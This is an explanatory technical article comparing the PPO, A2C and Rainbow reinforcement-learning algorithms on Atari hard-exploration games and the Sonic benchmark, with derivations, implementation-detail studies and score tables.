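# Comparing PPO, A2C and Rainbow on hard arcade games: the effects of tuning and network architecture

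## How PPO, A2C and Rainbow work, and what makes an arcade game hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many rounds the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Video games suit this research because they have a screen, a small set of moves and a score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a software interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, which gave researchers a common test bed.

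Researchers have compared PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) and Rainbow on these games and on harder ones. PPO and A2C are policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the agent's action probabilities directly. Rainbow is a value-based algorithm. It learns to estimate how much future reward each action brings, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. All three algorithms had been published by the end of 2017. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2017 to 2020, and their results conflict on which algorithm performs best on difficult games.

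### The learning loop

Play proceeds in environment steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $s_t$, usually a few recent screen images, and chooses an action $a_t$. The game returns a reward $r_t$, typically the change in score, and the next observation. The agent's task is to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all later rewards that shrinks the distant ones:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

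The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, customarily 0.99 on Atari, that reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, or under seven seconds of play, counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ivanov, 2019) compares discounting at 0.99 to playing with a 1% chance at every step of dying and earning nothing more.

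A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two kinds of value describe how well a policy does:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$V$ is the return to expect from situation $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$ throughout. $Q$ is the return to expect when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

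$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If the current policy scores 10 points on average from a position, and jumping there leads to an average of 12, the jump has an advantage of +2. The advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so an advantage measures an action only relative to the current policy.

Ivanov points out that an agent can choose moves from $Q$ alone but not from $V$ alone. With $Q$ for the best possible policy, it can play optimally by always taking the move with the highest $Q$. $V$ is not enough because the agent cannot tell in advance which situation each move will lead to. Rainbow learns $Q$ and needs no separate policy, while A2C and PPO keep an explicit policy and use $V$ to evaluate it.

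### A2C

A2C descends from A3C, the asynchronous version that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published. One network has two outputs: a probability for each action (the actor) and an estimate of $V$ (the critic). After a short stretch of play, the rollout, the algorithm moves the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t$$

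where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability is the change in weights that makes action $a_t$ more likely. Multiplied by the advantage, it becomes a push up for actions that went better than expected and a push down for actions that went worse.

An older method, REINFORCE, multiplies by the raw return instead. The resulting updates are correct on average but very noisy. If every return in a game lies between 100 and 200, REINFORCE raises the probability of every action the agent tries, and only the small differences between these large increases show which actions are better. Subtracting $V$ removes the part the returns have in common and leaves the average update unchanged.

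A2C estimates the advantage from a few steps of real play:

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The formula adds up $k$ actual rewards and uses the critic's estimate for the rest of the game. In the Atari experiments of Mnih and colleagues, $k$ was at most five. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between $V(s_t)$ and the sum of the other terms. Relying on the critic's estimate biases the gradient when the critic is imperfect, and Ivanov notes that the theoretical guarantees of convergence then no longer hold.

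The update is valid only for actions that the current policy chose. Each update changes the policy, so A2C uses each rollout once and then discards it. Ivanov gives this as the key reason policy-gradient algorithms usually need more play than value-based ones. Consecutive moments of one game also look almost alike, and neural networks train badly on near-duplicates, so Mnih and colleagues ran 16 copies of the game in parallel, each at a different point.

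In A3C, each copy updates the shared network as soon as it finishes its segment. A2C waits until all copies have finished their segments and then makes one averaged update. OpenAI reported that its A2C implementation performed better than its A3C implementation, and that it had seen no evidence that the noise from asynchronous updates helps. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that parallel play makes the samples more varied and training more stable, much as stored experience does in other algorithms.

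A2C explores by sampling its actions from the policy $\pi$. A small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions, slows the policy's collapse onto a single action. Neither the sampling nor the bonus steers the agent towards places it has not visited.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to use each rollout more than once. Repeating the A2C step on the same data, they found, often produces destructively large changes in the policy. Their remedy compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, through the ratio

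$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises a clipped version of ratio times advantage:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

Suppose the old policy chose a jump with probability 0.20, the jump had a positive advantage, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The objective increases until the probability reaches 0.22 and is flat beyond that, so this sample gives no gradient to raise it further. If the advantage were negative, the objective would be flat once the probability fell below 0.18. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the policy the wrong way, such as by lowering the probability of the good jump to 0.15. The unclipped term is then smaller and still has a slope, so the next gradient step raises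 the probability again.

The ratio is 1 at the start of each round, so the gradient of this objective equals A2C's. The two algorithms differ only from the second gradient step, and later work proved that A2C is PPO with particular settings.

On Atari, Schulman and colleagues collected 128 steps from each of 8 copies of the game, 1,024 steps in all, and trained on them for three passes in batches of 256. This gives twelve gradient steps per rollout, compared with one for A2C. They also estimated the advantage differently, using generalized advantage estimation. This method blends short-horizon estimates, which rely more on the critic, with long-horizon estimates, which rely more on actual rewards, and the hyperparameter $\lambda$ (0.95 here) sets the mix. PPO explores as A2C does, by sampling actions from the policy and adding an entropy bonus.

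Schulman and colleagues tested clipping itself on seven simulated robot tasks, which they chose because they need little computation. Scores were scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was −0.39 without any constraint on the policy. With clipping, it was 0.76 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3, so using clipping mattered much more on these tasks than the exact value of $\epsilon$. They did not repeat the test on Atari.

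### DQN and Rainbow

Rainbow grew out of DQN, the deep Q-network with which researchers at DeepMind first learned to play many Atari games from raw pixels. DQN's network takes in an observation and puts out one estimate of $Q$ per action. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate $Q_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ and the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}, a')$$

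which consists of one actual reward plus an estimate of the best continuation. A network that trains towards its own output can spiral out of control, and Ivanov describes estimates that could end up a million or more times too large. DQN therefore computes the target with a separate copy, the target network, which stays frozen between periodic refreshes.

The target depends on the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next, so the agent can train on data from an old policy. DQN keeps the last million transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which also breaks up the near-duplicates. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) lists settings for DQN and its variants in which the agent makes one update on 32 stored transitions after every four steps. Each step is therefore used in training about eight times on average, compared with three times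 in PPO and once in A2C.

DQN explores with the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest $Q$. This $\epsilon$, which is unrelated to PPO's, starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 over the first four million frames.

Hessel and colleagues combined six published additions to DQN in a single agent:

- Double Q-learning picks the next action with the current network but evaluates it with the target network, which counters the upward bias of taking a maximum over noisy estimates.
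- Prioritised replay draws a stored transition more often the larger its last training error was.
- The dueling network computes $V$ and the advantages in two separate streams and adds them up to $Q$.
- Multi-step learning sums several actual rewards, three in Rainbow, before the estimate takes over.
- Distributional learning predicts probabilities for 51 possible returns between −10 and 10 instead of one average.
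- Noisy networks replace $\epsilon$-greedy moves with random noise in the network's weights, which training can shrink faster in some parts of a game than in others.

Over 57 Atari games, Rainbow reached a median human-normalised score of 223%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human expert is 100%. DQN reached 79%. Hessel and colleagues then removed Rainbow's additions to DQN one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt performance most, and the full agent beat both of these reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning or the dueling network barely changed the median, although scores on single games rose or fell. The policy-gradient algorithms A2C and PPO also use multi-step returns, so they already have one of Rainbow's two most valuable additions.

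### The standard Atari set-up

Most comparisons on Atari use the setup from the 2015 DQN paper. It converts each colour screen into a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images, because a single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. A feedforward policy has no memory, so it chooses each action from this stack alone. The agent repeats each chosen action for four frames, so one environment step spans four frames of the game. During training, the setup treats the loss of a life as the end of the game and clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a 100-point prize and a 5,000-point prize count the same.

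The image network, which turns pixels into features, is small. It has three convolutional layers, which slide learned filters across the picture. The first has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the second has 64 of 4 by 4, and the third has 64 of 3 by 3. These layers feed a layer of 512 units, which feeds the outputs. The outputs are $Q$ estimates in DQN, and action probabilities plus $V$ in the actor-critic algorithms.

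Papers don't all use the same version of this recipe. An earlier DQN paper from 2013 has a smaller network, with 16 and 32 filters and 256 units. Mnih and colleagues used the smaller network in their tests on a handful of games and the 2015 network in their comparison on 57. Schulman and colleagues write that PPO and its rivals all used the policy network of Mnih and colleagues, but don't specify which one.

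Agents are usually trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions. A person would need about 39 days of uninterrupted play to reach that total, and Hessel and colleagues needed roughly ten days on one graphics processor to train Rainbow for that many frames. Schulman and colleagues stopped at 40 million frames, so their published scores for PPO and A2C cannot be compared directly with Rainbow's.

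### Four kinds of difficulty

Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms arranged in a pyramid, is the standard example of sparse reward. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to score its first points the agent must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left past an enemy, climb again and take a golden key. DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration scored 0 on the game after 200 million frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) says random exploration is highly unlikely to find rewards in such games within that many frames.

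*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives a more optimistic estimate, in which a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. At that rate, random play would reach the key a hundred times or more in 50 million steps. Finding a reward is then only part of the difficulty, because the agent must also learn from rare successes among many failures. Rewards in this game are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps ahead keeps about 5% of its value.

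The same game also has hidden state, meaning the screen leaves out something the agent needs. The first level contains four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but only once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors, so to finish the level a player must leave two easier doors shut. The screen shows how many keys the agent holds, but not how many it has spent or which doors it has opened, and stacking four frames does not recover this information. The obvious remedy is a recurrent policy, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Many games do not need one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that an Atari frame is strictly an observation and not the full state of the game, but that in many games it is informative enough to guide exploration.

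A game can also be hard because the agent must play levels it never saw in training. An Atari game has the same levels every time, so an agent can go far by memorising them. Mnih and colleagues tested A3C on Labyrinth, a 3D game that builds a new random maze for every episode. An apple earns 1 point, and a portal earns 10 and moves the agent somewhere else in the maze. The best strategy within the 60-second limit is to find the portal and keep returning to it. A recurrent A3C agent averaged about 50 points, evidence that it had learned a general way to search mazes. Researchers later tested PPO and Rainbow on unseen levels in Sonic the Hedgehog, Obstacle Tower and Procgen.

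A game can also be hard only because training stops early. On the shooter Zaxxon, the feedforward A3C agent of Mnih and colleagues scored 2,659 after one day of training and 24,622 after four. Double DQN, which is DQN with the first of Rainbow's additions, scored 8,593 after eight days on a graphics processor, so A3C was behind it after one day and well ahead after four.

Researchers who call an Atari game hard most often mean that its rewards are sparse, and they usually rely on a list by Bellemare and colleagues. Bellemare and colleagues first sorted the games by whether local exploration, such as $\epsilon$-greedy, is enough for a high score. They then split the games where it is not enough into ten with dense rewards, including Ms. Pac-Man and Zaxxon, and seven with sparse rewards. The seven sparse-reward games, called the hard-exploration games, are Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge,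 Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

The table gives A2C and PPO scores from Schulman and colleagues after 40 million frames. It also gives Burda and colleagues' scores for PPO without an exploration bonus, and the human averages they quote. Most of their runs lasted 1.97 billion frames. A dash marks a game that a paper did not include.

| Game | A2C, 40 million frames | PPO, 40 million frames | PPO, long runs | Average human |
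|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.0 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Gravitar | 194.0 | 737.2 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 42.0 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −55.0 | −32.9 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 91.3 | 69.5 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | – | – | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1,188 |

The list is often used, but it is only a rough guide to difficulty. A2C failed completely on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, while PPO had little trouble with it. In the scores that Mnih and colleagues collected, DQN gets 25.8 on Freeway and A3C gets 0.1. Neither A2C nor PPO ever scored above zero on Pitfall! or Venture, however long they trained.

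The Montezuma's Revenge row has two PPO scores, 42 from Schulman and colleagues and 2,497 from Burda and colleagues. In most of their runs, Burda and colleagues trained for about fifty times as many frames, and they used 128 copies of the game instead of 8. They also raised the discount factor to 0.999, used a recurrent policy, and tested with sticky actions, which means the game sometimes repeats the previous move so that fixed sequences of moves fail. The two scores alone don't show which of these changes mattered.

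Comparing PPO with Rainbow adds a change of algorithm to all such differences. The two also reuse data to different degrees, explore in different ways, and use hyperparameters that were tuned separately. When one scores higher, the cause could be its update rule or any of these other differences.

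## PPO and A2C as two settings of one algorithm

Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) proved in *A2C is a special case of PPO* that PPO and A2C differ only in their settings. PPO becomes A2C when it makes a single pass over each rollout and a few other settings take A2C's values. Software libraries for reinforcement learning usually offer the two as separate programs, and comparisons list them as rivals, but any gap between their published scores must come from those settings or from the code. Later experiments have measured the effects of several of these settings.

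### Why one pass gives the A2C gradient

PPO collects a rollout with the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and starts updating from that same policy. At the first gradient step nothing has changed yet, so the probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ is 1 for every action in the rollout. Clipping affects only ratios outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and 1 lies in the middle of it. Both terms inside PPO's minimum are then $\rho_t \hat A_t$, and the objective shrinks to

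$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t \hat A_t\right]$$

The old probability is a constant, so only the numerator of the ratio has a gradient. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta \rho_t = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta} = \rho_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

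The last step uses the identity $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$. With $\rho_t = 1$, the gradient of the whole objective is the average of $\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the rollout, which is the A2C update.

The two objectives have different values at this point but the same slope, and the optimiser uses only the slope. For the jump that the old policy chose with probability 0.20, the slopes of $\log p$ and $p/0.20$ at $p = 0.20$ are both $1/0.20 = 5$. If a gradient step raises the probability to 0.21, the slope of the logarithm drops to 4.76 while the slope of the ratio stays at 5. Beyond 0.22, clipping with $\epsilon = 0.1$ cuts PPO's slope to zero.

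The equality therefore lasts for only one gradient step. If PPO splits the rollout into minibatches, the equality ends after the first one, even in a single pass, because the update changes the policy. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a catalogue of the coding choices in OpenAI's PPO program, recommends looking for bugs by checking that every ratio is 1 in the first minibatch. If any ratio differs, the program has not correctly recomputed the probabilities with which the agent acted.

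### The settings that still differ

Huang and colleagues list seven differences between the usual implementations of PPO and A2C. One is PPO's clipped objective, which has no effect when the program makes only one pass over the data without splitting it into minibatches. The table shows the others, with the number of passes and the minibatches on separate rows.

| Setting | A2C | PPO on Atari |
|---|---|---|
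| Optimiser | RMSprop | Adam |
| Rollout length | 5 steps | 128 steps |
| Advantage estimator | Multi-step return ($\lambda = 1$) | Generalized advantage estimation ($\lambda = 0.95$) |
| Passes over each rollout | 1 | 3 |
| Minibatches per pass | 1 | 4 |
| Advantage normalisation | No | Yes |
| Value clipping | No | Yes |

RMSprop and Adam are rules for turning a gradient into a change in the weights. Both divide the step for each weight by the typical size of its recent gradients, and Adam also averages the gradients over recent steps.

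A2C's advantage estimate is a special case of PPO's. Generalized advantage estimation adds up one-step errors of the critic:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the $+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ in each error cancels the $-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ in the next. This leaves the rewards, the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout and $-V(s_t)$, which make up A2C's formula. At PPO's $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on later errors falls to a third after 18 steps, so PPO uses rewards well beyond the five available to A2C.

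Advantage normalisation subtracts the average advantage of the minibatch and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates steady. Value clipping applies PPO's idea to the critic, whose loss becomes

$$L^V = \max\left[(V_\theta - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right]$$

The critic then gains nothing from moving an estimate more than $\epsilon$ towards its target in one round.

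PPO and A2C update at about the same rate. If A2C runs 16 copies of the game, as in the A3C experiments of Mnih and colleagues, it takes one gradient step per 80 steps of play. PPO takes twelve per 1,024, or about one per 85. The difference is that PPO averages each gradient over 256 samples drawn from a much longer stretch of play.

To test the proof in code, Huang and colleagues trained the PPO and A2C programs from the open-source library Stable-Baselines3 on CartPole, a small task of balancing a pole on a cart. They gave PPO all of A2C's settings, including its constant learning rate of 0.0007, and started both programs from the same seed. After 3,000 steps, or 600 updates, they printed the sum of the weights in each part of the two networks. All twelve sums agreed to four decimal places. Any difference in the arithmetic would have grown over 600 updates, so the check rules out hidden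 differences between these two programs. It does not cover other libraries, whose versions of A2C and PPO may differ in other ways.

### The 49-game comparison

Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier papers on PPO and A2C were "essentially comparing two sets of hyperparameters of PPO". The best-known of these comparisons is in the original PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO, A2C and ACER, a policy-gradient algorithm that also trains on stored experience, on 49 Atari games, three times each. All three used the same policy network. Schulman and colleagues call their A2C and ACER programs well tuned, with settings chosen to maximise performance on this benchmark, but they print only PPO's settings. They counted the games each algorithm won under two measures:

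| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per episode over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Average reward per episode over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

The winner changes because one measure averages the score over all of training, while the other uses only the score near the end. Suppose one agent reaches 1,000 points in the first fifth of training and stays there, while another improves steadily and finishes at 1,500. The first agent has the higher average, about 900 against 750, but the lower final score. In at least eleven games, PPO led on average score but not on final score. PPO tended to learn faster and ACER to finish higher, at least when training stops at 40 million frames.

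In the paper's final scores, PPO beat A2C in 40 games, lost in 8 and tied in Venture, where both scored zero. Counting wins among PPO, A2C and ACER is a poor way to compare PPO with A2C, because ACER won most of the games in which A2C did well. The margins between PPO and A2C vary widely. On Kangaroo, PPO scored 9,929 and A2C scored 45, while on Crazy Climber PPO led by about 2%.

Some of A2C's failures seem to come from its settings. It scored 16 on Zaxxon, against 5,009 for PPO, but the closely related A3C agent of Mnih and colleagues did far better when it trained for four days, so an agent with A2C's update rule can evidently play the game. The 49-game table doesn't show whether PPO's advantage came from clipping, the longer rollouts, the extra passes or something else, because all of these changed together.

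PPO's scores also depend on which version of OpenAI's code produced them. On Breakout, the paper reports 274.8 for PPO and 303.0 for A2C. According to the ICLR Blog Track catalogue, a revised version of PPO scored 114.3 in OpenAI's October 2018 benchmark, and the last version, from January 2020, scores about 409. A2C's score is therefore higher than those of the first two versions of PPO but lower than that of the last.

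### Evidence from simulated robots

The most careful tests of single settings come from simulated robots, which take much less computation to train than Atari agents. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which limits each policy change with an explicit constraint and needs more computation. They found nine features in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out, including value clipping, reward scaling, a special way of setting the initial weights, and a learning rate that falls during training.

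They tested all 16 combinations of these four on two robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, using five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate all in place. Value clipping showed no benefit.

Engstrom and colleagues then crossed the choice of algorithm with the choice of code features, training at least 80 agents for each average:

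| Variant | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, code features tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding PPO's code features raised the score in all six comparisons, by 132 to 557 points. Switching from TRPO to PPO sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On Humanoid, the best variant was TRPO with PPO's code features.

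The last row seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues, whose robot agents did worse than random on average without clipping. Learning rates probably explain much of the conflict. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version and ended up with policy learning rates five to seven and a half times smaller than PPO's. Small steps keep the policy close to the old one even without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues see little difference between PPO with and without clipping, but on Walker2d the unclipped version scored 13% lower and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

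They also point out that clipping cannot constrain the first step of a round, which is A2C's step, because all the ratios are still 1. The size of that step depends on the optimiser, and in their Humanoid runs the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit that clipping is supposed to enforce.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. In each experiment, they varied a group of related choices at random and held the rest near OpenAI's defaults, with three seeds per configuration. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a researcher would get with that option after trying 20 random configurations of the other choices in its group.

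This design separates the effect of the loss function from that of the other differences between PPO and A2C. PPO's loss was the best on four robots and among the best on the fifth, while A2C's plain policy-gradient loss did worse on all five. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute A2C's weaker results to the extra passes, during which the data stop matching the current policy. Several passes were also crucial for learning from limited experience, so PPO's loss matters because it makes multiple passes usable.

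The other differences between A2C and PPO mattered less or favoured A2C. Generalized advantage estimation beat plain multi-step returns. Adam and RMSprop performed about equally well, advantage normalisation made little difference, and value clipping lowered scores at every threshold tried. Making the initial weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, a choice few papers mention, gave one of the largest gains, raising the score on Humanoid by 66%.

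### Evidence from video games

According to the ICLR Blog Track catalogue, it is uncertain how much of this carries over to Atari. The catalogue lists 37 details, of which 13 are core, 9 are for Atari, 9 for robots, 5 for recurrent policies and 1 for games with several simultaneous controls. It closely reproduces OpenAI's scores but does not test removing the details one at a time, so it does not show which matter most.

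Of the three features that Engstrom and colleagues found necessary in the robot experiments, only the falling learning rate is likely to matter when comparing PPO with A2C on Atari, and A2C can use it just as well. Reward scaling belongs to the robot set-up, and on Atari the program clips rewards instead. The special initial weights come from a routine in OpenAI's A2C code that PPO also uses, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between the two algorithms.

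In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used Atari to test two of the settings that separate A2C from PPO. They trained PPO on ten games for 100 million steps with five seeds. They kept each batch of collected data at 1,024 samples but replaced the usual 8 copies of the game and 128 steps per copy with 128 copies and 8 steps, and scores rose. So a short rollout like A2C's does not by itself hurt performance if enough copies run in parallel. On the robots, by contrast, Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that more copies and shorter rollouts caused sharp drops in performance on some tasks.

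Mayor and colleagues started from four passes over the data, the default in later PPO code, and found that eight lowered the scores. Doubling the number of game copies made up for the loss. So reusing data helps up to a point that depends on how varied the data are.

On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, PPO's extra passes over the data seem mainly to help the critic. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) found that three passes were best for ordinary PPO, but that a single pass was close to optimal for the policy when the policy and the critic were trained in separate phases. This suggests that multi-pass training helps PPO more by improving its value estimate than by letting the policy reuse data, which was the purpose Schulman and colleagues designed it for.

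Two PPO implementations can perform very differently even with matched settings. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) tested five popular ones on 56 Atari games, with feedforward policies and five runs per game. OpenAI's own implementation, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human reference score in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced their shortfall to a misleading code example, but the cause in RLlib remained unexplained.

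The three stronger programs still differed significantly on nine games. One cause was a test rule unrelated to how PPO learns: OpenAI's program let episodes run beyond 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, and the other two did not. On Atlantis, OpenAI's program averaged 2.09 million points without this limit and 0.85 million with it, in line with the others. Imposing the limit removed the significant differences on three of the nine games.

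### Is a good bundle of settings a contribution?

Even so, one can argue that PPO earned its reputation. Someone who wants a working agent needs a set of choices that work together, and Schulman and colleagues supplied one that beat their tuned A2C on 40 of 49 games with a single configuration. According to the ICLR Blog Track catalogue, clipping also performs about as well as TRPO's constraint with less computation. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO's loss kept its lead when everything else was equal, which strengthens the case. PPO can also use settings that A2C cannot, because it is not safe to make several passes over the same data with A2C's loss.

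This reply is convincing for a user, but it explains the scores less well because "PPO" refers to more than one configuration. The PPO paper specifies three passes on Atari, while OpenAI's later code makes four. The code also has features that the paper does not mention, and at least one of them, value clipping, appears to hurt performance. None of these studies ran the obvious experiment, which would start from A2C on the 49 games and change one setting at a time to PPO's value, with the code fixed and enough seeds to detect small effects. Until someone runs it, the 40-to-8 result is good evidence for PPO's published configuration on Atari but poor evidence about the clipped objective.

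The equivalence also affects comparisons with Rainbow. A paper that tests A2C, PPO and a single configuration of Rainbow has tried two configurations of one policy-gradient algorithm, so comparing the better of those two with Rainbow favors the policy-gradient algorithm.

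## PPO against Rainbow on Sonic, Obstacle Tower and Procgen

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers released three sets of games designed to stop agents from memorising fixed levels, and ran both PPO and Rainbow on each. Rainbow scored far higher on Sonic and on Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game. PPO was more reliable on Procgen, which keeps generating new levels. None of these rankings is firm. Pre-training on other levels raised PPO's score slightly above Rainbow's on Sonic, a reworked PPO climbed about three times as high as Rainbow on Obstacle Tower, and Rainbow learned almost nothing on Procgen until researchers changed how it was trained.

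The published settings imply that Rainbow made more gradient updates than PPO for the same amount of play in every comparison, about 5 times as many on Procgen and about 500 times as many on Sonic.

### The Sonic benchmark

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark built at OpenAI from three Sonic games for the Sega Genesis. It has 58 levels, 11 of which are set aside for testing. The levels are grouped into zones, each with its own scenery and objects, and levels within a zone differ mainly in layout. Each test level comes from a zone with more than one level, so an agent trained on the training levels has already seen most of the objects in the test levels, but not their layouts.

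An agent gets one million steps on each test level, or about 18 hours of play at normal speed. As on Atari, a step lasts four frames, and a form of sticky actions delays a new action by one frame a quarter of the time. The reward tracks how far Sonic has moved to the right. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000 points, and a speed bonus is worth at most 1,000 more. The score is the average over every episode in the million steps, so an agent that learns slowly scores low even if it ends up playing well.

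Because almost every step to the right earns a reward, both kinds of algorithm can make progress from scratch. But the reward can also discourage necessary backtracking. In one underwater level, the player must run left for a long stretch before the way forward opens, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get past this part. Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents only for passing the furthest point reached so far in the episode, which removes the penalty for turning back. PPO and Rainbow used this same reward and the same seven button combinations.

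They also ran JERK, a scripted program without a neural network. It ignores the screen, runs right while jumping at random, backs up when stuck, and replays its most successful button sequences more and more often. For a human reference, four people practiced on the training levels for two hours, then each played every test level for an hour.

| Player | Average over the million steps | Score at the end |
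|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,488.8 ± 42.8 | 1,755.1 |
| JERK | 1,904.0 ± 21.9 | 2,306.8 |
| Rainbow | 2,748.6 ± 102.2 | 3,706.3 |
| Rainbow, pre-trained | 2,969.2 ± 170.2 | 3,704.2 |
| PPO, pre-trained | 3,127.9 ± 116.9 | 3,926.3 |
| Humans | 7,438.2 ± 624.2 | – |

Without pre-training, Rainbow beat PPO on ten of the eleven levels, and its average score was nearly twice PPO's. PPO even lost to JERK. Nichol and colleagues attributed this to JERK's perfect memory of what it had done and its tailored exploration strategy, but the settings they gave PPO suggest another reason.

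### Counting the gradient updates

PPO on Sonic played a single copy of the game and collected a rollout of 8,192 steps, about nine minutes of play, before each round of learning. The minibatch was also 8,192 steps, so each pass over the rollout produced just one gradient update. With four passes, the million steps allow

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}192} \times 4 \approx 490 \text{ updates.}$$

Rainbow learns on a different rhythm. In the schedule that Hessel and colleagues published, it starts learning after 80,000 frames, which is 20,000 steps, and then makes its usual one update on 32 stored steps per four steps of play:

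$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 20{,}000}{4} = 245{,}000 \text{ updates.}$$

That is 500 times as many, assuming the Sonic agent followed the published schedule, which Nichol and colleagues imply but do not state. They write that they kept most of Rainbow's settings, and they list three changes: a wider range of possible returns, a replay buffer half the size, and constant values for settings that Rainbow normally changes during training. They do not list a change to the frequency of updates.

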